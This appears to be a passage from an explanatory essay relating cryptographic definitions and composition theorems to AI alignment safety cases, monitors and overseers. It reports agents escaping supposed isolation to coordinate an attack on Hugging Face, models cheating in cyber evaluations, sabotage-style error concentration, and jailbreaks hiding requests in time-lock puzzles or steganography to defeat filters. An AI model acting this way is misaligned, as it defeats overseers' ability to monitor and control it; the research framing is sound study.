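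The numbers would also go out of date, because continued training could make the agent more capable. It would then need fewer bad actions to sabotage a paper, and Z would fall. A safety case for an agent that never stops training would therefore need revision more than most. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for mostly justifying already-built systems, whereas engineers in other safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life.

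### The institute's position in 2026

Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2025 that their argument "is not strong with current techniques", and UK AISI does not appear to have published a stronger debate safety case since. In its research agenda, UK AISI treats asymptotic guarantees as one part of a safety case, alongside evidence from models' behaviour and internal workings, and says it wants theory that can show when training has converged. In February 2026, it also announced the first 60 grants for outside research from its Alignment Project, whose total funding had reached £27 million. Under *Information Theory and Cryptography*, one of its research areas, the project seeks proofs of what monitoring can and cannot detect, including impossibility results.

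The institute has also tested existing models for the kind of sabotage the sketch addresses. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models the role of coding assistants inside an AI company, looked for attempts to undermine safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage. By the rule above, 300 clean runs would show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100. But in other tests, UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody had trained these models by the sketch's method, so the results don't refute the sketch, but they are a reason not to assume that error rates start out low.

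Irving, a co-author of the sketch, has since left the institute to co-found Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that safety cases took up about 80 per cent of his advisory work at first, and that he gradually moved to broader questions while the institute split its safety case team into several teams.

In an October 2025 talk, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving described two worlds we might be in and said we don't know which one is ours. In "Adversaria", alignment is a security problem, and in "Basinland" it means steering training towards a region where models behave well. The calculation that assumes independent errors fits Basinland, while an agent that saves its errors for one run belongs in Adversaria.

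## Substitutes for a missing specification of alignment

Every simulation-based definition needs an ideal specification, like the trusted person in the salary example or the imaginary computation M in the debate safety case. Nobody has written one for an AI system that does what people want.

Specialists openly say that alignment lacks a definition. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (December 2025), Goldwasser says of the usual description of alignment as agreement with human values, "I don't even know what that means", and adds that human values seem to be a moving target. Vaikuntanathan, after presenting several slides on ways to defeat safeguards, noted that these were all attacks and that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment!" Aaronson sees the same difficulty in AI debate. The famous theorems about weak verifiers and untrusted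 provers all start from a claim already stated mathematically. He asks how anyone would state "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" that way, and suggests that doing so may be 90 per cent of the problem.

Researchers who want theorems despite lacking a specification of alignment need a substitute for it. They have tried a human demonstrator, an idealised process of human reflection, and a parameter left for others to specify.

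### A human demonstrator

Suppose a company trusts an employee's work and wants an AI to take over most of it. In the ideal world, the employee does all the work. The AI is safe if using it leads to much the same events as in the ideal world.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a guarantee of this sort. Earlier proofs covered only environments that restart, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. Without restarts, one mistake can take the imitator somewhere it has never seen the demonstrator act, and it may never get back. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the imitator keep asking the demonstrator for help. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and at every step does the following.

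1. It updates the models' probabilities using the actions the demonstrator has taken so far.
2. It makes a shortlist. A model stays on it if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives to that action.
4. It acts with those lowest probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and it uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

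Suppose there are two actions, and the three models on the shortlist give the first action probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. If the true probability of the first action is 0.6, the total probability that it is taken is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62.

As long as the true model is on the shortlist, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If it asks the demonstrator with probability θ, asking adds at most θ times the demonstrator's probability of taking that action. So no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator acting alone, and an action the demonstrator would never take stays impossible.

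Let w be the prior probability of the true model. The true model stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be well below w. The cost in queries is limited by

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ s, where s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

Since the sum is finite, queries must become rare, though they may never stop. If α stays a fixed fraction of w, halving w multiplies the limit by about 16. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could remove it.

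Now take any event B in the first t steps, and let P(B) be its probability if the demonstrator did everything. The probability that B happens under the imitator, with the true model on the shortlist throughout, is at most

t²s / (log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3)))³, where x = t²s / (27 P(B))

This limit shrinks towards zero as P(B) does, but extremely slowly. In an easy case with two actions, two equally likely models, α = 1/20 and 100 steps, the formula (using natural logarithms) gives a value below 1 only if the demonstrator would cause B with probability less than about 1 in 10^920. The theorem shows that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but it gives no usable figure for a real risk.

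The method did much better in a small simulation. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The imitator considers 531,441 possible models of the agent, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their taste. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times per run and no client left. Only three-eighths of the steps call for a recommendation, and the imitator asked on about 4 per cent of those. If all the models start out equally likely, s is above 10^50, which is too large to be a useful limit on queries in a run of this length.

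The setup guaranteed that the simulated agent was on the imitator's list. The theorems also require the imitated agent to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. The result about B also assumes that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it, which would fail if some clients disliked dealing with a machine.

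This approach is attractive because nobody has to define "bad". The guarantee covers every event that the demonstrator would almost never cause, including disasters that nobody has thought of. But it permits anything the demonstrator does fairly often, so if the employee regularly misleads customers, a perfect imitator will too. The approach also offers no way to exceed human ability except by working faster, more cheaply or in many copies. If the employee would almost never prove a famous conjecture, the theorem limits the imitator's chance of proving it, just as it limits the chance of a disaster.

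### Idealised reflection

People would often make better decisions with more time and knowledge. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, takes those better decisions as the ideal. Pablo's *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function in which a possible world's value is how good a person would judge it to be after ideal reflection.

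*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposed what Christiano believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not consider it an adequate solution. The goal was in effect a program that would output a utility if someone could run it for an extremely long time. Christiano later saw two problems. An AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract calculation. The hypothetical people in the calculation were also very unlike real people and might reach bad conclusions.

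Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in 2016, describes a simpler ideal. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. If Hugh needs three lemmas to prove a theorem, he asks the machine for each one, and the copies divide the lemmas further until each piece is small enough for one person. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano called it the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely. Beth Barnes explained the motive on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that one model of a good answer is what a human would say with more thought and resources.

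The definition of HCH refers to itself, so it can have more than one solution. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged and repeats the reply, a machine that always answers "yes" fits the definition, and so does one that always answers "no". A commenter, cousin_it, suggested a worse solution, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH is not unique if the chain of questions can go on forever, and that someone would have to rule out any bad solutions.

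Limiting the number of levels solves this problem but also limits what Hugh can do. The same commenter asked what ten levels could achieve if everyone had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people, who together do three million years of work. Christiano guessed that, in a slightly stronger version of the set-up, they could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, though he said most people were less optimistic. The commenter objected that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. The power of HCH depends on whether people can divide hard problems into pieces this small, and we don't know whether they can.

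The size of the tree also allows more errors. If one question in a million gets a persuasive but false answer, this tree will contain about a thousand such answers, and each can mislead the people above it. A more guarded Hugh could refuse to read suspicious answers, but Christiano points out that this would make the system less capable.

HCH rules out goals unrelated to human judgement, because it consists entirely of Hugh's judgements. It permits whatever Hugh would approve of, including cruelty if he is cruel, so Christiano's hopes for it assume someone "suitably prudent and wise". Unlike the demonstrator, HCH might greatly exceed human ability. But nobody can run it, so nobody can check how far a real system departs from it. The same difficulty led Dwork and colleagues to replace true probabilities with outcomes. Christiano's practical versions replace the perfect copies with a prediction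 algorithm. They can't be more capable than that algorithm, and he did not know whether they would be as capable.

### A predicate supplied from outside

A definition can also leave the ideal behaviour unspecified. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) use the name AIOracle for any system that learns from data and then answers prompts. They assume a predicate φ that takes a prompt, its context (such as the developer's instructions) and the result, and outputs 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. They stress that nobody can program φ. For example, if a user asks "What is my next meeting?" and the system answers that it is the one after the current meeting, the answer is correct but useless, and no algorithm recognises uselessness in general.

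An AIOracle is p-complete if, after undisturbed training, it gives a valid result with probability at least p. The prompt and context may come from any efficient algorithm that can read the available data but not the model. Villa and colleagues define security through a game.

1. The challenger trains the model in several rounds. Depending on its permitted access, the adversary may inspect the model between rounds and replace the training data.
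2. After training, the adversary may examine the finished model, only send it queries, or do neither.
3. The adversary chooses a prompt and, if its access permits, the context.
4. The AIOracle computes a result.
5. The adversary wins if φ outputs 0, unless a second predicate, ψ, classes the win as trivial.

The second predicate is necessary because an adversary that controls all the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly and then ask it about elephants. The advantage is

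Adv = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − p)

and the system is secure if no efficient adversary has an advantage above ε. If p is 0.98 and an attack makes 5 per cent of results invalid, the advantage is 0.03.

The advantage measures only the damage that an attack adds. If p is 0.6 and 40 per cent of results are invalid under attack, the advantage is zero, so developers must also require a high p. This is hard to achieve because the prompt may come from any efficient algorithm, including one that multiplies two large primes and asks for the factors. No known efficient method can find them, so p would be close to zero unless φ accepts "I don't know" as a valid answer. Whoever supplies φ must decide whether it does, and must settle similar questions for other prompts.

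Leaving φ unspecified is useful because some proofs work for any φ. For example, suppose one AIOracle proposes results and another accepts or rejects them by a further criterion. Villa and colleagues show that if each is 99 per cent complete for its own task, the pair is at least 98 per cent complete.

More can be proved when φ is simple. Suppose a classifier labels pictures as cats or dogs, and φ only checks the label. Suppose also that an adversary who has the finished model and knows every other training item can tell which of two labels one picture had with an advantage of at most ε. Flipping one training label then changes the probability of a given answer by at most 2ε, so flipping all n labels, until every cat is a "dog" and every dog a "cat", changes it by at most 2nε. But a model that learns from its data must give the opposite answers after the flips. Its accuracy therefore can't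 exceed 1/2 + nε, assuming that it learns equally well whichever name goes with which animal. With 10,000 pictures, an accuracy of 99 per cent requires an ε of at least 0.000049. If ε were negligible, the classifier would barely beat chance, for much the same reason that differential privacy can't use a negligible ε.

For general-purpose systems, whoever writes φ decides what the definition permits. Villa and colleagues say that companies or governments might choose censorship or even an "alternative truth". If a developer deliberately trains a model to tell users that elephants can fly, the model counts as aligned with its objectives. The security game protects against outsiders who try to make the system fail these objectives, but not against bad objectives.

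The game also treats the adversary as someone other than the model. A model that deceives its developers would only lower p, and only if someone who has not seen the model could find a prompt that reveals the deception. The definition is therefore better suited to protecting an agent from hackers than to addressing deceptive alignment. It does allow the system to exceed human ability, since φ could accept results that no person could produce. But people might then be unable to judge those results or tell who had won the game.

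### Why impossibility proofs need less

Theorists can prove some negative results without specifying alignment. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows under cryptographic assumptions that filters much weaker than the model they guard can't block everything harmful. The paper never defines harm; its main theorem requires only that the model can produce some harmful outputs, so readers can apply their own standard.

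Proving that a system never does harm requires a complete definition of harm. If there are 1,000 kinds of harm and a definition includes 999 of them, a proof of safety based on it can be correct while the system does the remaining kind of harm every day. An impossibility proof that relies on one of the 999 still holds despite the omission. Dwork and Naor likewise needed only one kind of leak to prove that Dalenius's goal was unachievable, and the breaker in the ELK game needs only one unambiguous lie.

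We also learn less about particular systems from impossibility results. Ball and colleagues show that there are models no weak filter can make safe, but they acknowledge that the ones they construct may behave in contrived ways. In their theorem on filtering outputs, they choose the standard of harm together with the model, so they show that some standards are impossible to enforce, but not necessarily the one people care about. Villa and colleagues add that a model that gives harmful answers to innocent prompts would already fail their completeness requirement.

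### Narrower specifications

Some researchers think a mathematical specification is attainable, at least for the dangers that matter most. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out an approach based on this hope, called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification.

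The specification can be narrow. For an AI that controls an insulin pump, it might require the patient's blood sugar to stay between two limits. Nobody has to define human values for that, just as Goldwasser and Micali didn't have to define everything people want from a telephone line. But the proof applies only to the patient in the mathematical model, and a real patient may respond differently. The imitation theorems have the same weakness. To prove that a general-purpose agent won't help cause a catastrophe, developers would need a model that covers how people and institutions react to what it does. Narrow specifications therefore look realistic for machines with limited effects, but much less so for the systems that worry alignment researchers most.

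Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a related safeguard called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own and could judge whether another AI's actions are dangerous. Ball and colleagues object that it can't reliably block harmful prompts if it is weaker than the AI it guards. If it is equally capable, they see little reason to use the untrusted AI at all. The second point is less convincing, because a company that wants an agent to carry out tasks can't simply replace that agent with a system designed not to act.

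Other researchers try to prevent only clear failures, as in the narrow version of ELK. The predicate then has to be right only about clear cases, which is far easier than judging every answer. However, the model may still mislead people through emphasis, omission or a convenient borderline interpretation.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu hoped that honesty in this narrow sense could still lead to a full specification. People would ask the AI simple questions about futures it could bring about. They would leave the larger decisions to better-informed people in a future they trusted, who could delegate in turn. This keeps indirect normativity but replaces the hypothetical thinkers with real people whom the AI would have to protect.

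Christiano pointed out a difficulty with this plan. People in one of these futures might realise that something had gone wrong in their past. If they reported it, the AI would choose a different future and they would never exist, so they might prefer to keep quiet. He said it was not clear how to handle this.

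## Safe components that combine into unsafe systems

Even a good specification for one AI system covers only that system on its own, but companies run many models at once and let them pass work to each other. Cryptographers have long known that components which each meet their definition can fail in combination, and they have worked out conditions under which this can't happen. Some guarantees can fail as soon as two systems run side by side, while others combine easily. In differential privacy, for example, the epsilons add up.

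### Encryption with a tag

Suppose a doctor sends Alice's records to a medical database. The doctor encrypts the records so that nobody else can read them. To let the database check who sent them, the doctor also attaches a tag, a short string computed from the message with a second secret key. A tagging scheme is secure if nobody without the key can produce a valid tag for a new message.

Bellare and Namprempre (2000), in *Authenticated Encryption*, analysed three ways of combining encryption with tagging. The most obvious is to encrypt the message, compute a tag on the same message, and send both. But many tagging schemes are deterministic, so a repeated message gets the same tag. An adversary in the encryption game can ask for an encryption of m₀ in step 2 and compare its tag with the one it receives in step 4. It wins almost every time, so its advantage is about 1/2 however good the cipher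 is. Both components still meet their definitions, because a secure tag doesn't have to hide the message.

Heninger's lecture slides, also called *Authenticated Encryption*, give the results for all three methods and an internet protocol that used each:

| Method | Used in | Always hides the message from an eavesdropper? | Always prevents forged ciphertexts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the message and tag the message | SSH | No | No |
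| Tag the message, then encrypt both | TLS 1.2 | Yes | No |
| Encrypt the message, then tag the ciphertext | IPSec | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means the combination works for every secure cipher and every secure tagging scheme. "No" means only that it fails for at least one such pair, so a particular product using the method may still be safe.

The second method can fail against an attacker who alters messages. Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, constructs a cipher that replaces each 0 in the message with 00 and each 1 with either 01 or 10, chosen at random, and then applies a one-time pad. An eavesdropper learns nothing from the result, but an attacker can learn a bit of the message by flipping both bits of the corresponding pair in the ciphertext. If the pair stood for a 1, it still does, so the tag is valid and the receiver accepts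 the message. If it stood for a 0, it decrypts to 11, which has no meaning, and the receiver rejects the message. The attacker learns the bit by seeing whether the receiver accepts, and can recover a whole password by repeating this each time the user logs in. If the sender had tagged the ciphertext instead, the receiver would have rejected every altered message, whatever the bit was.

Krawczyk also proved that the second method is safe with two common kinds of encryption. SSL, the predecessor of TLS, used these in practice, so its users were not in danger. But he warned that a change to the cipher that is harmless on its own could make the combination unsafe.

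People can also misapply a correct result about composition. In *Reconsidering Generic Composition*, Namprempre, Rogaway and Shrimpton found that an international standard, ISO 19772, cited Bellare and Namprempre in support of its own scheme for tagging ciphertexts. Bellare and Namprempre's theorem would have required the scheme to pick a random starting value for each encryption and to tag that value along with the ciphertext, and the standard did neither. In a common mode of encryption, flipping a bit of the starting value flips the same bit in the first block of the decrypted message. An attacker could therefore turn "PAY 100" into "PAY 900", since the usual codes for 1 and 9 differ in a single bit, and the tag would still be valid. Namprempre and colleagues also examined 160 ways of combining a tagging scheme with the kind of encryption that standards describe. They found eight that are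 always secure with good bounds, and 148 that are meaningless or wrong.

### Two proofs at the same time

*On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Goldreich and Krawczyk, 1990) constructs two protocols that are each zero-knowledge, meaning that they reveal nothing except that a claim is true, but that leak a secret when a prover runs both at once. *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2006) explains the idea using puzzles that the prover can solve, but whose solutions the verifier can neither find nor recognise. The two parties first run an ordinary zero-knowledge proof and then do the following.

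1. The prover sends a puzzle.
2. The verifier replies with an attempted solution and a puzzle of its own.
3. If the solution is correct, the prover reveals the secret. If not, the prover solves the verifier's puzzle.

In a single run, the verifier has almost no chance of solving the prover's puzzle. The solution it receives in step 3 doesn't help either, because the verifier can't tell it from a random string, which the verifier could have generated itself. But a verifier in two simultaneous runs receives two puzzles, A and B. In the first run, it answers A with nonsense and submits B as its own puzzle. The prover solves B, the verifier sends that solution back in the second run, and the prover reveals the secret.

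No sensible designer would add these steps, but Goldreich and Krawczyk also have a result about natural protocols. In the standard proof that a number is a square modulo N, the parties repeat a short exchange many times to make cheating unlikely. Doing all the repetitions at once would be quicker, but Goldreich and Krawczyk prove that no simulator that treats the verifier as a black box can show that this faster version is zero-knowledge, unless squares are easy to recognise. This doesn't prove that the faster version leaks anything, but all the zero-knowledge proofs known at the time had simulators of this kind.

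The original definition of zero knowledge fails even when a protocol is run sequentially, because the verifier can use something from the first run in the second. Cryptographers had already proposed a repaired definition that lets the verifier start with any auxiliary information, including a record of earlier runs. Goldreich and Krawczyk's example satisfies the repaired definition but still fails when run in parallel.

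### Universal composability

Canetti's tutorial gives another example, a variant of Rackoff's observation about key exchange. Two people run a secure protocol to agree on a secret key, with an added rule that either of them will answer "yes" to anyone who sends the correct key and "no" to anyone who sends a wrong one. The rule is harmless until they use the key, because nobody else can guess it. But if one of them uses the key as a one-time pad to send either "buy" or "sell", an attacker can flip the ciphertext bits wherever the code for "buy" has a 1 and submit the result as a guess at the key. The guess is correct exactly when the message was "buy", so the answer reveals the message.

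One could extend the definition of key exchange to cover this use of the key, and extend it again for the next use. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) avoids these repeated extensions by representing everything outside the protocol, including other protocols, their adversaries and the human users, as a single algorithm called the environment.

1. Someone writes an ideal functionality, which is a program for an imaginary trusted party. For a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, the program accepts a value from the sender, tells the recipient that it has one, and reveals it when the sender says so.
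2. In the real world, the parties run the protocol in the presence of an adversary. The environment chooses their inputs, sees their outputs, and can exchange messages with the adversary at any moment.
3. In the ideal world, the parties use the trusted party, and a simulator takes the adversary's place.
4. The environment guesses which world it is in. The protocol is universally composable if every efficient adversary has a simulator for which no efficient environment guesses noticeably better than chance.

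In an equivalent version of Canetti's earlier definition, the environment may interact only before the protocol starts and after it ends. Simulators for that definition often rewind the adversary, which means they run it to some point, go back, and try a different message. They can't do this if the environment interacts throughout the protocol.

In return, Canetti can prove that replacing an ideal component with a universally composable protocol keeps the larger system secure. For example, an auction that is secure when its bidders use ideal envelopes remains secure when they use a universally composable commitment protocol instead. If some efficient environment could notice the replacement of one envelope, then that environment, the auction and the other envelopes would together form a bigger efficient environment that could tell the real commitment from the ideal one. The definition rules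 this out. If there are many envelopes, the proof replaces them one at a time, just as the reduction for the 1984 encryption scheme changed one message into another bit by bit. If each replacement changes the probability of any outcome by at most δ, replacing 1,000 envelopes changes it by at most 1,000δ, which is still negligible if δ is.

An auction needs something this strong. In Torben Pedersen's commitment scheme, a commitment to the bid x is gˣ·hʳ, where g and h are public and r is random. This hides the bid perfectly, and the bidder can't feasibly change it later. But a rival can multiply the commitment by g to get a commitment to x + 1 without knowing x. Once the first bidder reveals x and r, the rival can reveal x + 1 and r and win by one pound. With ideal envelopes this is impossible, because the rival has to give the trusted party a specific number and doesn't know x.

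Requiring universal composability makes some tasks impossible. Canetti and Fischlin's *Universally Composable Commitments* shows that two parties with no outside help can't have a universally composable commitment protocol. Suppose they had one, and consider a dishonest sender who only passes on messages that the environment writes. The simulator must give the trusted party the committed value at the start, so it has to work out the value from those messages alone. Because it can't rewind the environment, it has no powers that an ordinary recipient lacks. A dishonest recipient could therefore run the simulator to learn an honest sender's value before the sender reveals it, which a commitment is supposed to prevent.

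The usual solution is a trusted setup, such as a public random string that neither party chose. In the ideal world, the simulator generates the string and can build in a secret that opens envelopes. In the real world, nobody should know such a secret, so users have to trust whoever produced the string.

### What a group of models would have to satisfy

A company that has tested its models one at a time could try to use Canetti's theorem to conclude that they are safe together. The theorem requires each component to behave like its ideal functionality in every efficient environment, including environments that contain the other components. Nobody has written the ideal functionality for a general-purpose model. Even if someone had, tests cover only some environments, and other models in the system may send a model messages that no tester thought of. The errors would also have to be far smaller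 than they are. If each of 1,000 components departs from its ideal with probability 1 in 10,000, the theorem adds these probabilities and so allows the whole system to depart from its ideal up to 10 per cent of the time.

The other option is to rely on isolation. According to Canetti, the earlier simulation-based definition holds under composition as long as no two protocols run at the same time. Similarly, results from testing models individually might carry over if the models can't influence each other in use. Some theorems explicitly assume isolation. In a multi-prover proof, for instance, a verifier questions two provers separately, and the proof of soundness no longer holds if the provers can talk to each other.

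Isolation failed on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

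This example shows that developers can be wrong about whether their agents are isolated, although it doesn't show safe components forming an unsafe system, because nobody had shown that each agent was safe on its own. Any calculation that treated the agents as independent would also have been wrong. The debate safety case is vulnerable to the same mistake because it relies on an offline datacentre and regular resets to keep an attack from spreading over several runs. Capable agents may look for ways around such barriers, so a safety argument should include evidence that the agents are isolated.

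Isolating the models from each other is also not enough if someone else can combine what they produce. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that people can complete a harmful task by combining a capable model that refuses to do it with a weaker model that would comply but can't manage it alone. Checking each output separately also cannot always detect what the outputs reveal together. In the example of the nurse's salary, no test of a single random share can reveal anything about her pay, but anyone who has all the shares can add them up to get her salary.

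Formal results about composition in AI are still modest. In the theorem by Villa and colleagues about pairing a system that proposes results with one that checks them, failure probabilities add up much as they do in the replacement theorem. Their definition covers only prompts from algorithms that have not seen the model, so the theorem doesn't obviously apply when a model checks proposals from another copy of itself, which is an easy and natural arrangement.

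Canetti's framework may not be the best one to copy. Maurer and Renner (2011), in *Abstract Cryptography*, note that frameworks like his have one central adversary who controls all the corrupted parties. That covers misaligned models that all collude, but it can't represent misbehaving parties whose goals conflict, and AI debate depends on such a conflict. Maurer and Renner drop the central adversary. They also prefer definitions that state what a component builds and from which resources, because attack-based definitions may leave it unclear what happens when components combine. A safety argument written this way would list "a channel-free environment for 1,200 agents" as a resource that somebody has to supply.

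### Many weak overseers

Combining components can also make a system safer. In two posts from 2016, *Reliability amplification* and *Security amplification*, Christiano asked how to build a trustworthy overseer out of many less trustworthy ones. He needed this because schemes like HCH, which split a hard question among many helpers, create more opportunities for error. If an answer depends on ten decisions, each wrong 1 per cent of the time, and any wrong decision ruins it, the answer is wrong almost 10 per cent of the time.

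Reliability amplification uses redundancy to bring the error rate back down. Let three overseers each judge whether an action is safe, let each be wrong with probability p, and go with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 10 per cent, this is 2.8 per cent. A second vote among three such groups lowers it to 0.23 per cent with nine overseers, and a third level of voting lowers it to about 1 in 63,000 with 27.

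The objection is that the errors of AI overseers are probably correlated. Copies of one model have the same weights, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. The result of a vote depends heavily on how the errors coincide, although each overseer below is wrong exactly 10 per cent of the time:

| How the three overseers' errors coincide | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
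| Independently | 2.8% |
| All three fail together on 2% of cases, and otherwise err independently | 3.9% |
| Always all three together | 10% |
| Always exactly two together | 15% |

In the second row, adding more overseers can't bring the error rate below 2 per cent. In the last row, each pair is wrong together on 5 per cent of cases, so the vote is wrong more often than a single overseer. This pattern is unlikely to arise by accident, but an attacker who could fool each overseer only 10 per cent of the time would choose it. Measuring each overseer's accuracy separately would not distinguish these cases.

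Cryptographers can amplify weak guarantees because they can create independence. In 1982, Andrew Yao showed how to turn a function that is only slightly hard to invert into one that is very hard to invert, by applying it to many inputs at once. An attacker who inverts a single input 90 per cent of the time, and treats 200 of them separately, will invert them all about once in 1.4 billion attempts. The proof also has to deal with attackers who treat the inputs jointly. The inputs are independent because the user draws each one at random. A developer can't draw the flaws of 200 overseers independently at random, and retraining the same model with a different random seed may well reproduce the same flaws.

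Security amplification addresses a harder problem, in which someone searches for an input that makes the overseer misbehave. If one input fools every copy, a vote among copies doesn't help. Christiano proposed breaking the input up so that no overseer reads more than a small piece. An overseer limited to 20-bit messages has only about a million possible inputs, so a developer could test its response to every one. A page of text has far too many possible versions to test this way.

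This works only if people can divide difficult judgements into pieces that small, which is as uncertain here as it is for HCH. An attack may also be spread over many pieces that each look harmless, like the shares of the nurse's salary, so testing every piece would not reveal it. Christiano aimed only to make the combined overseer harder to attack than its parts, not to remove all bad inputs. Repeating the process might then make attacks steadily harder to find.

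## Teaching cryptographic definitions to alignment newcomers

The two main ways for newcomers to alignment to learn to write and attack definitions are to take a university course from cryptographers and to practise the builder-breaker game from the ELK report. In this game, one side proposes a training method and the other describes a case where it fails.

### A course at MIT

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan taught their course on cryptography and machine learning at MIT in spring 2026. MIT CSAIL's *Graduate courses* lists it among the advanced graduate courses, but students don't need to have studied cryptography. The only prerequisites are one course in algorithms and one in machine learning, and the instructors can waive them.

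The schedule has 26 sessions. The first five include two on machine learning and two on the basics of cryptography. The course then covers watermarking (marking a model's output so that people can recognise it later), verification, robustness and alignment, and privacy. Only two sessions list alignment as their topic, and the students' notes on the first are about backdoors. A final project counts for 45 per cent of the grade, problem sets for 25, notes on one lecture for 20 and participation for 10.

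In the opening lecture, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan present their recipe, which starts with defining the task and ends with proving a solution secure under an assumption. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and filters against them show how the recipe can lead to an impossibility result instead. The task is to block harmful prompts, the adversary is a user who can write any prompt, and the filter has to be much faster than the model it protects. The assumption is that people can make time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. A user can then hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. A filter might try to block anything that looks like a puzzle, so the proof also uses steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking text. In 2025 researchers got past the safeguards of several commercial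 chatbots with a simple version of this trick, in which the model had to decode the request before answering it.

The slides list three responses to such a result. Students can weaken the definition, for example by accepting a filter that stops only some harmful prompts. They can weaken the adversary, perhaps to a user who writes only in plain English. Or they can look for a new kind of assumption, such as trusted hardware or a limit on how many participants collude. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan conclude that developers have to give up the requirement that the filter use little computation, and use computing time to check each prompt when the model runs.

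They also warn students that machine learning differs from cryptography. If you pay someone to run a fixed program, you only need a proof that they ran it correctly, but a proof that a company followed its training procedure does not show that the resulting model is accurate, fair or aligned.

### What to learn first

Newcomers can start learning cryptographic definitions before they study number theory. For its general cryptography course, MIT (2022) expected students to know algorithms, complexity theory and discrete probability, and to be comfortable writing proofs from the first lecture. MIT (2025) provided reviews of probability and reductions, and left the number theory review session until October.

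Newcomers can also leave particular ciphers for later. The MIT slides assume that one-way functions exist, then derive pseudorandom generators, encryption and watermarking from that assumption step by step. Students can follow the derivation without knowing which function is hard to invert. They will need some number theory later if they want to judge how plausible the assumption is.

Newcomers need quantifiers, the "for every" and "there is" in a definition, from the start. Albrecht asks his students whether a fixed string of bits can look random. For every fixed string, there is a program that recognises it, because the string can be written into the program. No fixed string can therefore fool every program, so a generator of random-looking bits has to start from a random seed.

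The order of the quantifiers matters just as much in alignment. If "for every safety test, there is a bad model that passes it," each bad model might still fail some other test, so running all the tests might catch every bad model. If "there is a bad model that passes every safety test," running all the tests would still miss that model.

Newcomers also need to learn to write a security game that someone could play. Albrecht shows his students an unplayable one, in which the challenger picks a random rearrangement of all possible blocks of bits. For blocks of 128 bits, writing down the rearrangement would take a table with 2^128 entries. The solution is to fill in an entry only when the adversary asks for it. In alignment, a game is more often unplayable because the challenger would need to know something that nobody knows.

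The third skill is to look for trivial winners, which are useless systems that satisfy the definition. Albrecht's "cipher" that outputs the message unchanged is one, because it meets the requirement that an eavesdropper can't learn the key. It is worth testing any definition against a system that always gives the same output, one that refuses to answer, and one that copies its input. Albrecht also tells students to name the definition a scheme meets and explain what that means, instead of saying the scheme "is secure". People who call a model honest could likewise name the definition of honesty it meets and explain what that means.

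Students can practise on problems that have no settled definition. In Columbia's *COMS E6261*, an advanced cryptography seminar, students discussed model-stealing attacks and defences against them, and had to consider how to define the security of a successful defence.

### The ELK contest

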